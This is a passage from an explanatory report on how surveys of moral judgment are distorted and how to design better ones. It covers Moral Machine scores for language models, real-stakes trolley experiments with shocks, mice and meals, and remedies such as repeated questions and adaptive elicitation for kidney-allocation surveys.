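Researchers also use public answers as a standard for judging language models. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, gave several models up to 50,000 dilemmas, calculated their nine AMCEs and measured how far these were from the human ones:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}\left(\text{AMCE}_k^{\text{model}} - \text{AMCE}_k^{\text{human}}\right)^2}$$

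A lower *D* means a closer match. A follow-up paper, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), scored 75 model configurations and found that *D* falls by about 21% for each tenfold increase in model size. Size accounted for about half of the variation. Models that reasoned at length before answering were closer to the human results, especially if they were small.

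The score uses the human AMCEs as the target, including any distortion in them. If slips had reduced the AMCE for age from 0.69 to 0.49, a model that reproduced people's true preference would be 0.20 away from the target on age, while a model that copied the weakened figure would match it exactly. A model that ignored age would be 0.49 away, although most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to ignore it. The prompt in the 2023 study also told the models to choose one of two cases, and the analysis excluded replies that didn't. One version of Llama 2 almost never gave a valid answer, so the results omit it.

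Takemoto observed in 2023 that the models' preferences were often stronger than people's, and suggested that the models might be more uncompromising. The human figures are averages over people who disagree, so they would look mild even if every visitor were uncompromising. If 74.5% of visitors always saved the younger group and the rest always saved the older one, the AMCE for age would still be 0.49, though each visitor's own AMCE would be 1 or −1. A language model that answers consistently is more like one of those visitors than like their average.

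Some of the improvement with size that Takemoto found could also come from better reading. Small models that misread long scenarios would give partly random answers, which would pull their AMCEs towards zero and away from the strong human preferences for saving people over pets and more lives over fewer. Repeating some dilemmas with the two cases swapped would show how much of each model's distance from human preferences comes from inconsistent answers.

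## Do people act as they say they would?

The effects described so far were all found by comparing one set of survey answers with another. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people choose in a hypothetical setting and what they choose when the consequences are real. Repeating a question won't reveal it, because a respondent can say every time that they would press a button and then not press it when it matters.

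Researchers cannot put pedestrians in front of a car to test whether people act as they say they would, so they have used smaller stakes, such as money, charity meals, and electric shocks to mice and people. Their results differ in size and even in direction, partly because the researchers did not all ask the same thing.

### What is right, what you would do and what a machine should do

Moral surveys often blur three questions, and different behaviour would be needed to check the answers to each.

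| Question | Example | Real behaviour that could check it |
|---|---|---|
| What is right? | Is it acceptable to swerve into one person to save five? | How people judge, blame or punish someone who has really done it |
| What would you do? | Would you swerve? | Whether they swerve |
| What should a machine or institution do? | Should a self-driving car swerve? | Votes on binding rules, or complaints and verdicts after a crash |

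Behaviour can show only whether people judge a real event as they judged its description, not whether an act is right. *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* (Colman, Gold and Pulford, 2019) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which the victims were quiz contestants who could lose their winnings. Moral judgements of the real case differed from those of the hypothetical one.

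Of the three questions, only "What would you do?" calls for a prediction, so it is the only one whose answer a person's own actions can prove wrong. As the research on wording showed, people can sensibly say that an act is acceptable and that they wouldn't do it. Some surveys now record the two answers separately. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, asked English and Chinese participants how likely they were to sacrifice one person for five, and then how many people out of 100 would find their choice morally acceptable.

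People's purchases are a poor check on what they think machines should do. Someone could vote for a rule that saves the most lives and still prefer a car that protects its passengers.

Moral Machine respondents said what a car should do. Nearly all the experiments with real stakes test what participants do themselves, so they are only indirect evidence about the Moral Machine's results.

### Twenty pounds or another person's pain

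FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each. In each of 20 rounds, another person was due to receive an electric shock, and the participant could spend up to £1 to weaken it. Paying the full £1 cancelled the shock, and paying nothing left it at its strongest. Participants kept whatever they hadn't spent, and a random multiplier at the end could turn it into as much as £200. They had met the other person and had felt a weak shock themselves. The other person was working for the researchers, and the apparently live video of the shocks was a recording.

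Participants kept £12.52 on average, and every one of them kept something. Another 26 people only read a short description of the situation. They said they would keep £1.53 on average, and just 7% said they would keep any money. The researchers also described the task to 88 other people, and 74% wrongly predicted that participants would do less harm when the shocks were real.

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers asked the question. The written version asked people whether they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep it. The published average and standard deviation are almost exactly what would result if two of the 26 people had kept the whole £20 and the other 24 nothing. In the real task, people could compromise, for example by paying 40p in each round. Recruitment also differed, as the real group had signed up for a study of economic decisions, while the written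 version described a psychology experiment about shocks.

FeldmanHall and colleagues then tried three more detailed hypothetical versions. The first was a longer written description, and the second took people through all 20 rounds on a computer. The third copied the real experiment, including the meeting and the sample shock, except that the money and the other person's shocks were imaginary. People kept more money in each successive version, and the 15 people in the third kept about as much as those playing for real money. With groups this small, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference, but they found no sign that real consequences mattered once the tasks were otherwise the same.

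The researchers' explanation is that a bare description leaves people to imagine the situation for themselves, and the rule against hurting others comes to mind more easily than the temptation of £200. This is mildly encouraging for survey designers, because a fuller description seems to have much of the same effect as a real stake. The explanation also limits how far the study applies to the Moral Machine or the kidney surveys, which never offered respondents a personal reward for choosing one victim over another.

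### Children's meals and caged mice

Two other experiments removed personal gain and came closer to the trolley problem. The first was by Gold, Colman and Pulford in 2014, and Colman and colleagues summarise it in their 2019 paper. It concerned children in a Ugandan orphanage who were each due to receive a donated meal. If the participant did nothing, five children would lose their meals, but clicking a switch would make one other child lose a meal instead.

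Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought 192 students at Ghent University into a laboratory one at a time. Each student saw a cage with five mice and a cage with one mouse, both wired to an electroshock machine. The experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button, which would send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students read a written version of the same dilemma and were asked whether they would press the button.

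| Decision | Said they would act | Acted |
|---|---|---|
| Meals, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |
| Mice, Ghent students | 66% | 84% |

People were less willing to redirect the loss of a meal than the hypothetical answers suggested, and more willing to redirect a shock. A model trained on the hypothetical answers would have correctly predicted what most British participants and most Ghent students did. It would also have predicted that a large majority of the Chinese participants would act, but they were evenly divided.

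Colman and colleagues warn against generalising from pain to other kinds of harm, and doubt that people treat mice as they treat human victims. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) reply that the meals experiment differed considerably from their own. The meals existed only because of the experiment, so the children gained overall whatever participants chose. The outcome was also weeks away and on another continent, whereas the mice were in the room. Both sides may be right, since the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference reversed the result.

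The order of the questions may also have contributed. Both groups of students had rated ten hypothetical dilemmas, most of which involved harming someone more directly than by flicking a switch. The real group did this one or two weeks before seeing the mice, while the hypothetical group did it just before answering the question about them. In the trolley experiments, people who had just judged Push were less likely to approve of Switch. The same effect could have lowered the 66%. If it did, real consequences make less difference than the mouse study suggests.

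### Did the hypothetical answers predict anything?

A survey can accurately predict how many people will do something even if it often mispredicts what each person will do. If 70% of people say they would press a button and 70% press it, they may not be the same people. The overall share may be enough for a model of public judgement, but individual predictions matter if a researcher fits a model to each person or wants to know whether the answers express a lasting moral outlook.

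The mouse study became well known for its result on individuals. In the ten dilemmas, students had rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person for several. Those who approved more were more likely to say they would press the button in the hypothetical version, with an odds ratio of 2.14. In the real version the odds ratio was only 1.35, which could easily be due to chance. Personality measures were no better at predicting behaviour. For instance, students with more antisocial traits approved more of sacrifice in the written dilemmas but were not significantly more likely to press the button.

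The written answers did predict doubt and discomfort about the real decision, which were lower among students who had approved more of sacrifice. Among students who pressed the button, those who had approved more of sacrifice also pressed it sooner.

Colman and colleagues object that the study's ten dilemmas asked what was appropriate, while the laboratory tested what people did. A weak link between them may therefore reflect the difference between judging and acting as much as the difference between imagined and real situations. In 2015, the same team had examined both judgements and actions in the meals experiment. More participants thought it permissible to click a switch than to drag a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat, but the researchers found no significant difference in how often people did each. Individuals' judgements about what was right were still related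 to what they did.

Their other main objection is to the deception. Many students have heard of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which the shocks were fake, and might have guessed that these were fake too. Bostyn and Roets answer that they measured suspicion directly and that it made no difference to the results. Only 12 participants were certain that no shock would come, and most of the group felt very uncomfortable. But participants said they had been 55% sure, on average, that the shocks were fake, so for many of them the "real" dilemma was partly hypothetical.

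### Shocks that people felt

Bostyn's next project used neither mice nor deception. In *Beyond Hypotheticals*, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2024) had 438 participants choose whether to let two people receive a painful electric shock or redirect it to a third person. The three were working with the researchers, and the shocks were real, though safe. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn explains that participants had answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier. In the laboratory, they could do nothing, or walk up to the third person, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder. They then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again.

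This time, people's hypothetical answers predicted what they did. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), an expanded version of the paper, adds a second study, for a total of 794 participants, and calls the prediction moderate, but Bostyn's own essay calls the connection "only very modest". By either description, the hypothetical answers predict some of people's behaviour but leave most of it unexplained.

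In the first version of the paper, 35% of participants changed their decision the second time, as did about a third of the larger sample. When people rated hypothetical trolley dilemmas twice, a week apart, only 14% of verdicts crossed the midpoint. Most of those who changed their decision about the shocks did so deliberately, to share out the pain, because somebody had already had a shock and somebody else had not. One participant reported consciously doing the opposite of the first choice.

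Bostyn also writes that a person's first decision gave no clue to the second. That can be true even though about two-thirds of people repeated themselves. If 77% of people redirected the shock each time, and the two decisions were unrelated, the share who switched would be

$$2 \times 0.77 \times 0.23 = 0.354$$

or about 35%. Some people's wish to stay consistent may have offset other people's wish to be fair.

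A pairwise comparison of kidney patients has no such history. A patient who isn't chosen in question 3 doesn't come back in question 9 having already missed a transplant. A Bradley–Terry model gives each option a fixed score, so it can't represent taking turns either. This omission matters for an institution that makes the same kind of decision every day, because people may care about the overall pattern of its decisions. The respondents who liked the idea of cars alternating between types of victim may have had a similar concern.

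In the shock studies, neither the distance from which people had to act nor the sex of the people at risk significantly affected what they chose. In written dilemmas, the contrast between Push and Switch is among the largest effects known. *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) also reports that people are less willing to sacrifice someone who feels physically close. Neither the shock studies nor the 2015 meals experiment found a matching difference in real behaviour. The actions they compared were much less extreme than pushing someone to their death, so this doesn't show that the reluctance disappears in real life, but it does suggest that a model trained on written dilemmas could give physical contact too much weight.

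### Why the mouse study and the shock study disagree

The simplest explanation is that the two results disagree less than they seem to. The published figures for the real mouse dilemma are compatible with an odds ratio anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.7. That range includes both 1, which would mean no link, and the 2.14 from the hypothetical version. Evans and Brandt tested whether the two odds ratios differed and found no significant difference. Bostyn and Roets accept this but point out that the study was far too small for that test. In 2019 they still thought the link with real behaviour was probably weaker.

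The mouse dilemma also produced little variation to predict. Since 84% of students pressed the button, only about 30 refused, and any difference between the two groups depends on those 30. Sacrificing one to save five is an easier decision than sacrificing one to save two, so people's differing principles may have had more influence in the later study, which also had more than twice as many participants.

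The later dilemma was also closer to the written ones, since both involved human victims. Participants had less reason to suspect a trick, and by the second choice they had watched the shocks happen. Any of these changes could have strengthened the link, but we can't tell from the two studies which did. *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) describes the evidence from mice as mixed, citing a 2025 replication by Bostyn's team among other work.

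Dickinson's own experiment tested whether hypothetical answers predicted choices over a much longer period. The 301 participants had answered six hypothetical trolley problems online four or five years earlier. They now saw 15 new ones in which bags of money replaced the people, each bag being another participant's $1 bonus. Pulling a lever would destroy the bags on the side track, and doing nothing would destroy those on the main track. The researcher drew groups and scenarios at random to decide which choices would count.

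People who had always chosen the smaller number of deaths in the old survey were 13 percentage points more likely to always choose the smaller loss of money in the new one. The link was weaker, and not significant by the usual two-sided standard, when the analysis included only scenarios with money on both tracks, the only ones in which saving some people's money means destroying someone else's. Results for other types of choice were mixed. A dollar is also a very small stake, and each choice had only a small chance of counting. Still, a detectable link after four years suggests that hypothetical answers reflect something fairly stable about people.

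In the same data, people who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, made up of puzzles that are easier to get right by thinking twice, were more likely to minimise losses when real money was at stake. In the earlier hypothetical survey, high scorers had been less likely to minimise deaths. A model that used this trait to predict people's real choices from their hypothetical ones could get the direction of its effect wrong.

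### What virtual reality adds

Researchers can't use real consequences in traffic dilemmas, but they can make the scene more lifelike. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* distinguishes between experimental realism, which a study has if participants find it engaging and take it seriously, and mundane realism, which it has if the situation resembles everyday life. The classic trolley problem has little of either. A driving scene in virtual reality can have more of both, but the choices remain hypothetical because nobody gets hurt.

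Earlier studies had found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person for several in virtual reality than on paper. *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the same was true of dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine. In the first study, 43 people wore a headset and 42 used an ordinary screen. Everyone chose which of two obstacles to spare. The obstacles were animals and people of different ages. Twenty trials showed the road from the driver's seat, and 20 used text and simple markers instead. People with headsets had about four seconds to decide, while those at a screen had no time limit.

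The second study put all 93 participants in headsets and left out the animals. It compared the four-second limit with a shorter one of 1.2 seconds in the driving scene and 1.6 seconds with text.

The choices were similar under every method. Across conditions, participants spared children in about 90% of cases, women and girls in about 60% and elderly people in about 10%. The researchers concluded that the methods measure much the same thing. They had suspected that traffic dilemmas might be less sensitive to presentation than trolley problems, because driving is familiar and people mostly have to compare the potential victims. In a trolley problem, people have to weigh the number of lives against a rule that forbids killing directly.

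The clearest exception concerned the elderly. In the second study, showing the scene instead of text raised the value participants put on elderly people by 4.6 on the log-odds scale, where the overall estimate for being elderly was −6.9. The first study found a shift in the same direction but was inconclusive. Near the extremes of the scale, even a shift this large changes few decisions. Moving from −6.9 to −2.3 raises the probability of sparing someone from 0.1% to about 9%. Seeing an old person may make people more reluctant to hit them than reading the word "elderly" does. Participants may also have sometimes failed to recognise an elderly figure in a fast-moving scene, which would pull the estimate towards zero without any change in moral views.

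Driving scenes change the question as well as the realism, because a participant at the wheel answers "What would you do?" from the driver's viewpoint, and viewpoint affects people's answers. So although the results are reassuring about using text in place of virtual reality, they don't show that either method measures how people want a driverless car to behave.

### Willingness and trade-offs

Economists have compared hypothetical and real choices for much longer than moral psychologists, because companies and governments need to know whether people will pay what they say they will. Haghani and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed research on the gap between stated and real choices in surveys that ask people to choose between options with several attributes. This bias was often negligible in health research, but studies in transport and consumer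 research regularly found a substantial one. Results on the value of the environment were mixed. Researchers also define the bias in different ways, which makes its size hard to compare across studies.

Across these fields, many studies found that people misstated how much they would pay in total, or how likely they were to take up an offer at all, but that their stated trade-offs between attributes matched those in their real choices. This is the most useful pattern for moral surveys. Economists call such a trade-off a marginal rate of substitution, which is the ratio of two weights in a model that adds up weighted attributes.

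Suppose that a survey about kidney allocation gives a weight of 0.20 to each year on the waiting list and 0.10 to each year of life gained. A committee making real decisions might concentrate harder and choose less randomly, which would raise both weights by half. The ratio would stay the same:

$$\frac{0.20}{0.10} = \frac{0.30}{0.15} = 2$$

In both settings, a year of waiting counts for as much as two years of life. The settings differ only in random error, but comparing the raw weights would make that difference look like a 50% bias. The finding about trade-offs therefore depends on first correcting for scale, which is how much random error shrinks all the weights together.

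Respondents to the kidney surveys only make trade-offs, because somebody always receives the organ. On this evidence, hypothetical bias should affect these surveys less than a survey about whether people would donate a kidney or ride in a driverless car. The mouse and meals experiments fit this distinction at least loosely, because the gaps between hypothetical and real choices concerned whether people would step in at all, which is more like taking up an offer than weighing one attribute against another. If that comparison holds, the Moral Machine's figure for staying on course is more open to doubt than its figures for age or the number of lives.

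That is an extrapolation, though. The review covers applied economics, where people often choose for themselves and know from experience what they like, whereas nobody has experience of choosing which stranger dies. FeldmanHall and colleagues' participants also faced a trade-off, between money and someone's pain, and their choices changed a great deal between the short description and the laboratory.

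### Is the real choice the better guide?

Real choices are better evidence than survey answers for predicting what people will do. But a model of public moral judgement is usually meant to help decide what a machine or institution should do. For that purpose, if people act differently from how they said they would, that doesn't show their answers were wrong.

Nearly everyone who read FeldmanHall and colleagues' short description said they would give up the money, but everyone in the real experiment kept some of it. Few people would conclude from this that a hospital's allocation software should accept payment for letting patients suffer. The real choices show how strong the temptation was. The hypothetical answers are probably closer to what the same people would call right, and would make better training data for a machine that has nothing to gain.

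Time pressure is another reason for caution. The students had 20 seconds to decide about the mice, and some of the drivers in virtual reality had little more than one. A human driver in an emergency can't avoid this, but engineers write a car's rules long before any crash. In the studies of self-driving cars that varied thinking time, people under time pressure gave different answers from people who had longer. Copying real emergency reactions would build the effects of that pressure into a machine that doesn't face it. Fear and self-interest raise the same problem. People who only imagine being the passenger tend to favour the passenger, and a real passenger would have a much stronger motive to do so.

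On the other hand, people in real situations can notice reasons that a short description leaves out. Some participants in the shock study thought it was worse to suffer alone than alongside someone else. Others thought that whoever had already had a shock should be spared the next one. Both are moral considerations that a survey designer could easily have missed. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets add that people may choose their hypothetical answers partly to look virtuous, and may misjudge their own inclinations because they have never faced such a choice.

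The researchers also argue that students who pressed the button for the mice acted out of genuine concern for the greater good, because antisocial traits did not predict who pressed it. The lack of a link is weak evidence about the students' motives, particularly when so few of them refused to press it.

*What is the right question for moral psychology to answer?* (Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang, 2019) offers a different defence of hypothetical answers. Very few people will ever have to make a trolley-like decision, but many will judge someone who has. This also applies to machines, since most people will never program a car or allocate a kidney but may sit on a jury, vote for a regulator or decide whether to trust a hospital. What they find acceptable therefore matters even if it doesn't predict how they would act.

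Researchers could decide whether to use people's survey answers or their real choices by asking them later, when they are no longer under pressure, whether they would want their real choice to become a rule. Someone who kept £12 while a stranger received shocks might well say no, but a person who switched victims to be fair might say yes. In that case, the researcher has learned something from the real choice that wasn't in the survey answers.

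The experiments described here did not let participants set a binding rule for others. Researchers could ask people to vote on who should receive the shocks in later sessions, and then carry out the result. The vote would have real consequences, but the voters would have time to think and no money at stake. This is much closer to the position of a public deciding how its machines should behave.

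## Which survey designs reduce the distortion?

Survey designers can reduce distortion by changing the questionnaire, even though few can hold a binding vote. No single change removes every distortion, and most add questions, cost money or tire respondents, so designers need to know which distortions matter most in their own survey.

### Shuffling the order

Random order adds no expense, and the hospital-bed survey by Johnston and colleagues is a thorough example. Each participant answered ten questions chosen by an algorithm and ten random ones. Half saw the algorithm's questions first, and the other half saw them last. Between the two sets, everyone worked on three short puzzles meant to clear the first set from their minds. The software also randomized the left and right positions.

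The researchers then checked whether their main result depended on the order of the two sets or on the side of the screen, and found no significant difference. But with fewer than 100 people in each order, they could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

Randomising the order of questions spreads the influence of earlier ones evenly but doesn't remove it. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) lists no carry-over, meaning that earlier tasks don't affect later answers, among the standard assumptions behind surveys that give each person several tasks. Only a person's first answer is sure to meet this assumption, so a designer can check for carry-over by comparing the weights people give each attribute in their first answers with those in their later ones. A case as extreme as Push is best placed last, because it tends to make people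 stricter about the cases that follow.

### Repeating and rewording questions

Clayton and colleagues repeat a question to estimate random slips, which takes little extra effort. R-universe's *Correct Measurement-Error Bias*, which documents the team's software, describes the repeated question as no additional burden, though adding a sixth question to a five-question survey makes it a fifth longer.

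People comparing kidney patients make far more errors on close cases, so a moral survey should repeat a different, randomly chosen comparison for each person. The repeats will then include easy and hard cases in the same proportions as the survey, and researchers can estimate a separate error rate for each level of difficulty.

Giving each half of the sample a different wording tests for a framing effect without adding questions, and shows which way the wording shifts answers. To measure how many people would switch, researchers have to show the same people both wordings and also repeat some questions unchanged. Without the repeats, they can't tell a response to the wording from an ordinary slip, which was the problem with the similar requests in PluriHarms.

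Neither test shows which wording is right. A designer can try to state both sides of each outcome, but this reduces framing effects without removing them.

### Letting people decline, and asking what should count

Letting people treat both alternatives equally keeps a survey from recording preferences they would rather not express. How often people use this option depends on the design. In the hospital-bed survey, participants said they were indifferent on only 9% of questions, and 54% of participants never said so. In the kidney survey that offered a coin flip, participants chose it in 30% of their answers.

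One possible reason is that the hospital-bed survey compared whole policies on 14 measures, which gave people more reasons to prefer one. The wording may matter too, because someone who thinks it wrong to rank two patients may want to flip a coin without being "indifferent" between them.

An indifference option also allows a simple attention check. The last question in the hospital-bed survey sometimes showed two identical policies, and the researchers excluded anyone who claimed to prefer one of them.

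The simplest way to learn whether people think an attribute should count is to ask them. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a donor kidney. Before showing them any patients, they asked which features should and should not matter. Almost everyone said, without prompting, that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not matter.

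People don't always keep to these answers. One participant said that a patient's weekly working hours shouldn't matter, but later gave them weight as a sign of quality of life. A designer could therefore ask half the sample before the comparisons and half afterwards, to see whether the comparisons change people's views. The questions should also offer more options than yes and no, because some participants wanted to use a doubtful feature only to break ties. These questions take little time, but they don't show how much weight a feature should have, so the survey still needs comparisons.

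### Reminders, certainty ratings and oaths

Economists have tried many ways to make hypothetical answers more like real choices. In the second part of *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, Haghani and colleagues reviewed 56 tests of ten types of remedy. The table covers the seven that a moral survey could most easily adopt.

| Method | What respondents do | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
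| Reminder, known as "cheap talk" | Read that people often answer differently when nothing is at stake, then try to answer as if the choice were real | Often lowered the amounts people said they would pay, but results were mixed when compared with real choices |
| Certainty rating | Rate how sure they are of each choice | Removed most of the bias in some studies, but the wrong adjustment could increase it |
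| Statement about consequences | Read that their answers may influence a real decision | Made people more likely to believe this, with no consistent effect on their answers |
| Oath | Promise to answer honestly | No change in three of four choice experiments |
| Honesty priming | Do a word puzzle that includes words about honesty | Worked in some studies and had no effect in others |
| Reminder that they can refuse every option | Read it once, or before every question | Removed or reduced the bias in one test when repeated, but a single reminder added nothing to cheap talk |
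| Time to think | Keep the questions overnight or longer | Lower stated values in health surveys, but one study found answers further from real behaviour |

Haghani and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly work, especially in combination, and recommend that every choice experiment use at least one. That advice is harder to apply to moral surveys. Most of the evidence concerns what people would pay for food or environmental protection, where researchers usually expect stated amounts to be too high. About half of the tests had no real choices for comparison and counted a fall in the stated amount as a success. In moral dilemmas, nobody knows the direction of the bias in advance, and the experiments with meals and mice found biases in opposite directions. A script telling respondents that people usually exaggerate could therefore make their answers less accurate.

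Cheap talk may also help least with difficult moral questions, where it is most needed. The review reports that Silva and colleagues (2012) found it helped only when participants considered the task easy. Another study found that it reduced the bias but may also have made people's preferences less consistent.

Certainty ratings can help researchers find the comparisons on which people are most likely to make mistakes, even when the direction of the bias is unknown. The review cites evidence that respondents choose more randomly when they are unsure. But dropping unsure answers would leave out people who find a case difficult for good reason.

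Haghani and colleagues advise matching the remedy to the likely cause of the distortion. If people want to look good, a survey can ask what the average person would choose. In several studies this lowered the amounts people said they would pay, but in a moral survey it would replace people's own judgements with their guesses about others. If people can't picture the situation, a fuller description should help, as it did in the experiment with money and electric shocks. If they think their answers don't matter, the survey can explain how the answers will be used, provided the explanation is true. The organisers of the US exercise on kidney allocation could truthfully say that a committee would see the results, but a university team studying driverless cars usually can't promise that.

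### Choosing the next question from earlier answers

Randomly chosen comparisons waste some of a respondent's time because many have obvious answers. Adaptive elicitation, also called active learning, uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next comparison.

The algorithm in the hospital-bed survey starts with every possible set of weights that a person might give to the features of a policy. After each answer, it discards the sets that don't fit, with some allowance for inconsistent answers. If *U* is the collection of weights still possible, *u* is one set of weights and *x* is a policy, the algorithm recommends the policy that solves

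$$\max_{x}\ \min_{u \in U}\ u \cdot x$$

This policy has the highest worst-case value across the remaining weights. The next question is the one that would raise that value the most if it received the least helpful answer.

The survey had 25 policies, which make 300 possible pairs, and the algorithm showed each person ten of them. At the end, participants compared the policy it recommended with one recommended based on their answers to ten random questions. Of the 193 people in the analysis, 155 preferred one of the two. The published figures imply that 94 of them chose the algorithm's policy and 61 chose the other.

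This is good evidence from real users that adaptive questions can lead to better recommendations, though the advantage was moderate. The algorithm's policy happened to appear on the left for 117 people and on the right for 76, so any habit of clicking on the left would have favoured it, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference. The test also took place in a single session, so it doesn't show whether people would have preferred the same policy a week later.

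The same efficiency makes adaptive surveys vulnerable to early mistakes. Suppose a survey is meant to measure how many extra years on the waiting list would make up for ten fewer years of life gained. For one respondent the figure is five. A simple algorithm starts with a range of 0 to 16, tests the midpoint, keeps the half that fits the respondent's answer and repeats.

The algorithm starts with eight years. If the respondent correctly favours the patient who has waited longer, the next questions are about four, six and five years, and the final estimate is close to her real view. If she answers the first question wrongly, the algorithm searches only above eight and asks about 12, 10 and 9. Even if she answers all of these correctly, the estimate will be between eight and nine, because the algorithm never returns to the range that contains her real view.

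The questions also become harder as the algorithm approaches the respondent's balance point of five years, where she has no preference. If each year away from that point adds 0.5 to the difference in a Bradley–Terry model, she will choose the patient she favours 82% of the time when the survey asks about eight years, but only 62% of the time when it asks about four or six. An adaptive survey therefore collects most of its answers where they are least stable, and its respondents will look less consistent than equally careful people who answered random questions.

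More sophisticated algorithms, including the one in the hospital-bed survey, allow for some errors. To see how much this helps, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who were inconsistent in various ways. They compared random questions with two adaptive methods. One chose the comparison closest to the point where the model predicted the person would switch, and the other, a Bayesian method, chose the comparison expected to provide the most information.

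When people made mistakes mainly on close choices, the Bayesian method still learned faster than asking random questions. When their weights fluctuated from one question to the next, as they might if people construct their preferences while answering, neither adaptive method had much advantage. The methods also gained little or nothing when people used if–then rules that the model could not represent.

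The worst results came when simulated respondents changed their priorities late in a complicated survey. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, the adaptive methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because they were still choosing questions to suit the old priorities. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered. The simulated priorities changed at a fixed time, but changes in a real survey could be less predictable because the choice of questions might itself cause them.

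Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving later ones more weight. This makes sense if people are still learning what they think. But if early cases distort later answers, the first answers are the least distorted, and this remedy would discard or discount them. A designer has to find out which is happening before choosing a remedy.

Adaptive questions are therefore most useful for learning the views of a few people who can each answer many questions, such as the members of a hospital committee. In a survey of the public, the standard AMCE calculation requires random comparisons, so a designer who uses adaptive questions should also include enough random comparisons to estimate the effects and check the model.

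### Asking for reasons

Comparisons record people's choices but not their reasons. Many participants in the interviews by Keswani and colleagues thought that years on the kidney waiting list should count. Some saw a long wait as a sign of urgent need, some saw it as a measure of suffering, and others thought it fair to serve people in turn. A preference model could give all these participants the same weight on waiting time, although they would disagree about a patient who joined the list yesterday and needs a kidney at once.

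The interviews also revealed rules that don't fit a weighted sum. Half of the participants applied thresholds, such as treating any number of dependants alike, or otherwise changed a feature's scale. Some ignored small differences and then decided by one important feature, and others gave each patient points.

Interviews can influence people too. The researchers told participants that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and several then treated waiting time as important only within that range. Their thresholds may have come from the briefing. People may also invent reasons after deciding, and some participants confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. Interviewing twenty people can uncover such rules, but the sample is too small to estimate how common they are.

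The models by Cousins and colleagues are designed to learn these rules from choices alone. For each attribute, the model fits a curve that can bend, jump or depend on another attribute. In the curves fitted to one participant in the kidney data, a patient's first dependant mattered much more than the second, and life gained counted only when the patient had no dependants. The model predicted 78% of this participant's choices, compared with 76% for a standard weighted sum, which captured neither rule.

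The average gain in accuracy was very small. On the two sets of real kidney choices, the new models were right 90% of the time, and the weighted sum was right 90% and 89% of the time. On simulated people who followed rules from the interviews, the new models were right 89% of the time and the weighted sum 85%. The new models' main benefit is that people could inspect the rules and object to them, but nobody has tested whether users understand or trust them. The models also can't represent cyclic preferences or the effect of which patient appears first. If the questionnaire leads people to use a threshold, the model will learn it as if it were part of their morality.

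### Does deliberation make answers more stable?

Asking people to explain a choice can change their minds. In the interviews, 4 of the 20 participants changed an opinion while discussing it. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two of them reconsidered whether dependants should matter. Deliberation can therefore make answers less stable at first, even if it eventually leads people to a view they can defend. The researchers did not interview anyone again, so we don't know whether the new opinions lasted.

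A forced delay of 15 seconds did not reduce order effects in the trolley experiments, but longer delays look more promising. In Cook and colleagues' (2007) experiment on vaccine choices, as described by Haghani and colleagues, people who had a night to think gave fewer answers that failed consistency tests. However, those choices were about health and money, and may not be a good guide to decisions about strangers' lives.

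Keswani and colleagues suggest combining interviews with citizens' assemblies, in which selected members of the public discuss a policy and try to agree on it. To test whether discussion makes answers more stable, researchers could randomly assign people to discuss the cases or just answer them, then ask everyone the same questions two and four weeks later. If discussion helps, the discussion group's answers should change less between those two surveys than the other group's. Agreement within a group is not enough to show that discussion helps, because people may just follow the most confident member.

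### A survey of 1,000 people

Suppose a designer can ask 1,000 people 20 questions each about kidney allocation. Using all 20,000 answers for new comparisons would give the most precise estimates, but the questionnaire's order and framing could still distort them. The table shows a more informative plan.

| Type of question | Per person | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| New random comparison | 14 | 14,000 |
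| Earlier comparison in the same words, with sides and attributes shuffled | 2 | 2,000 |
| Earlier comparison in different words | 2 | 2,000 |
| Should this attribute count? | 2 | 2,000 |

Half the sample mainly sees "Which patient should receive the kidney?" and the other half mainly sees "Which patient should go without?" Each group's reworded questions use the other version. Half of each group can also choose a lottery.

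Losing 6,000 new comparisons does little harm. If the patients differ on an attribute in half of the comparisons, and 65.5% of answers favour the patient with the advantage, the gap between the two patients is 31 percentage points. The standard error of that gap rises from 0.95 points to 1.14, and the increase is smaller if each person's answers tend to be alike.

If 80% of the identical repeats match, people are slipping about 11% of the time, and correcting for these swapping errors raises the gap from 31 points to 40. The repeats reduce precision by about a fifth of a point but reveal an error of nine points. With 2,000 repeats, the designer can also check whether people slip more on close cases by comparing four levels of difficulty, with 500 repeats in each.

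Suppose only 74% of the reworded comparisons match. The six-point difference has a standard error of about 1.3, so it is very unlikely to be chance, and it shows that the wording changes some answers. Comparing the two halves of the sample shows whether those changes favour a particular kind of patient.

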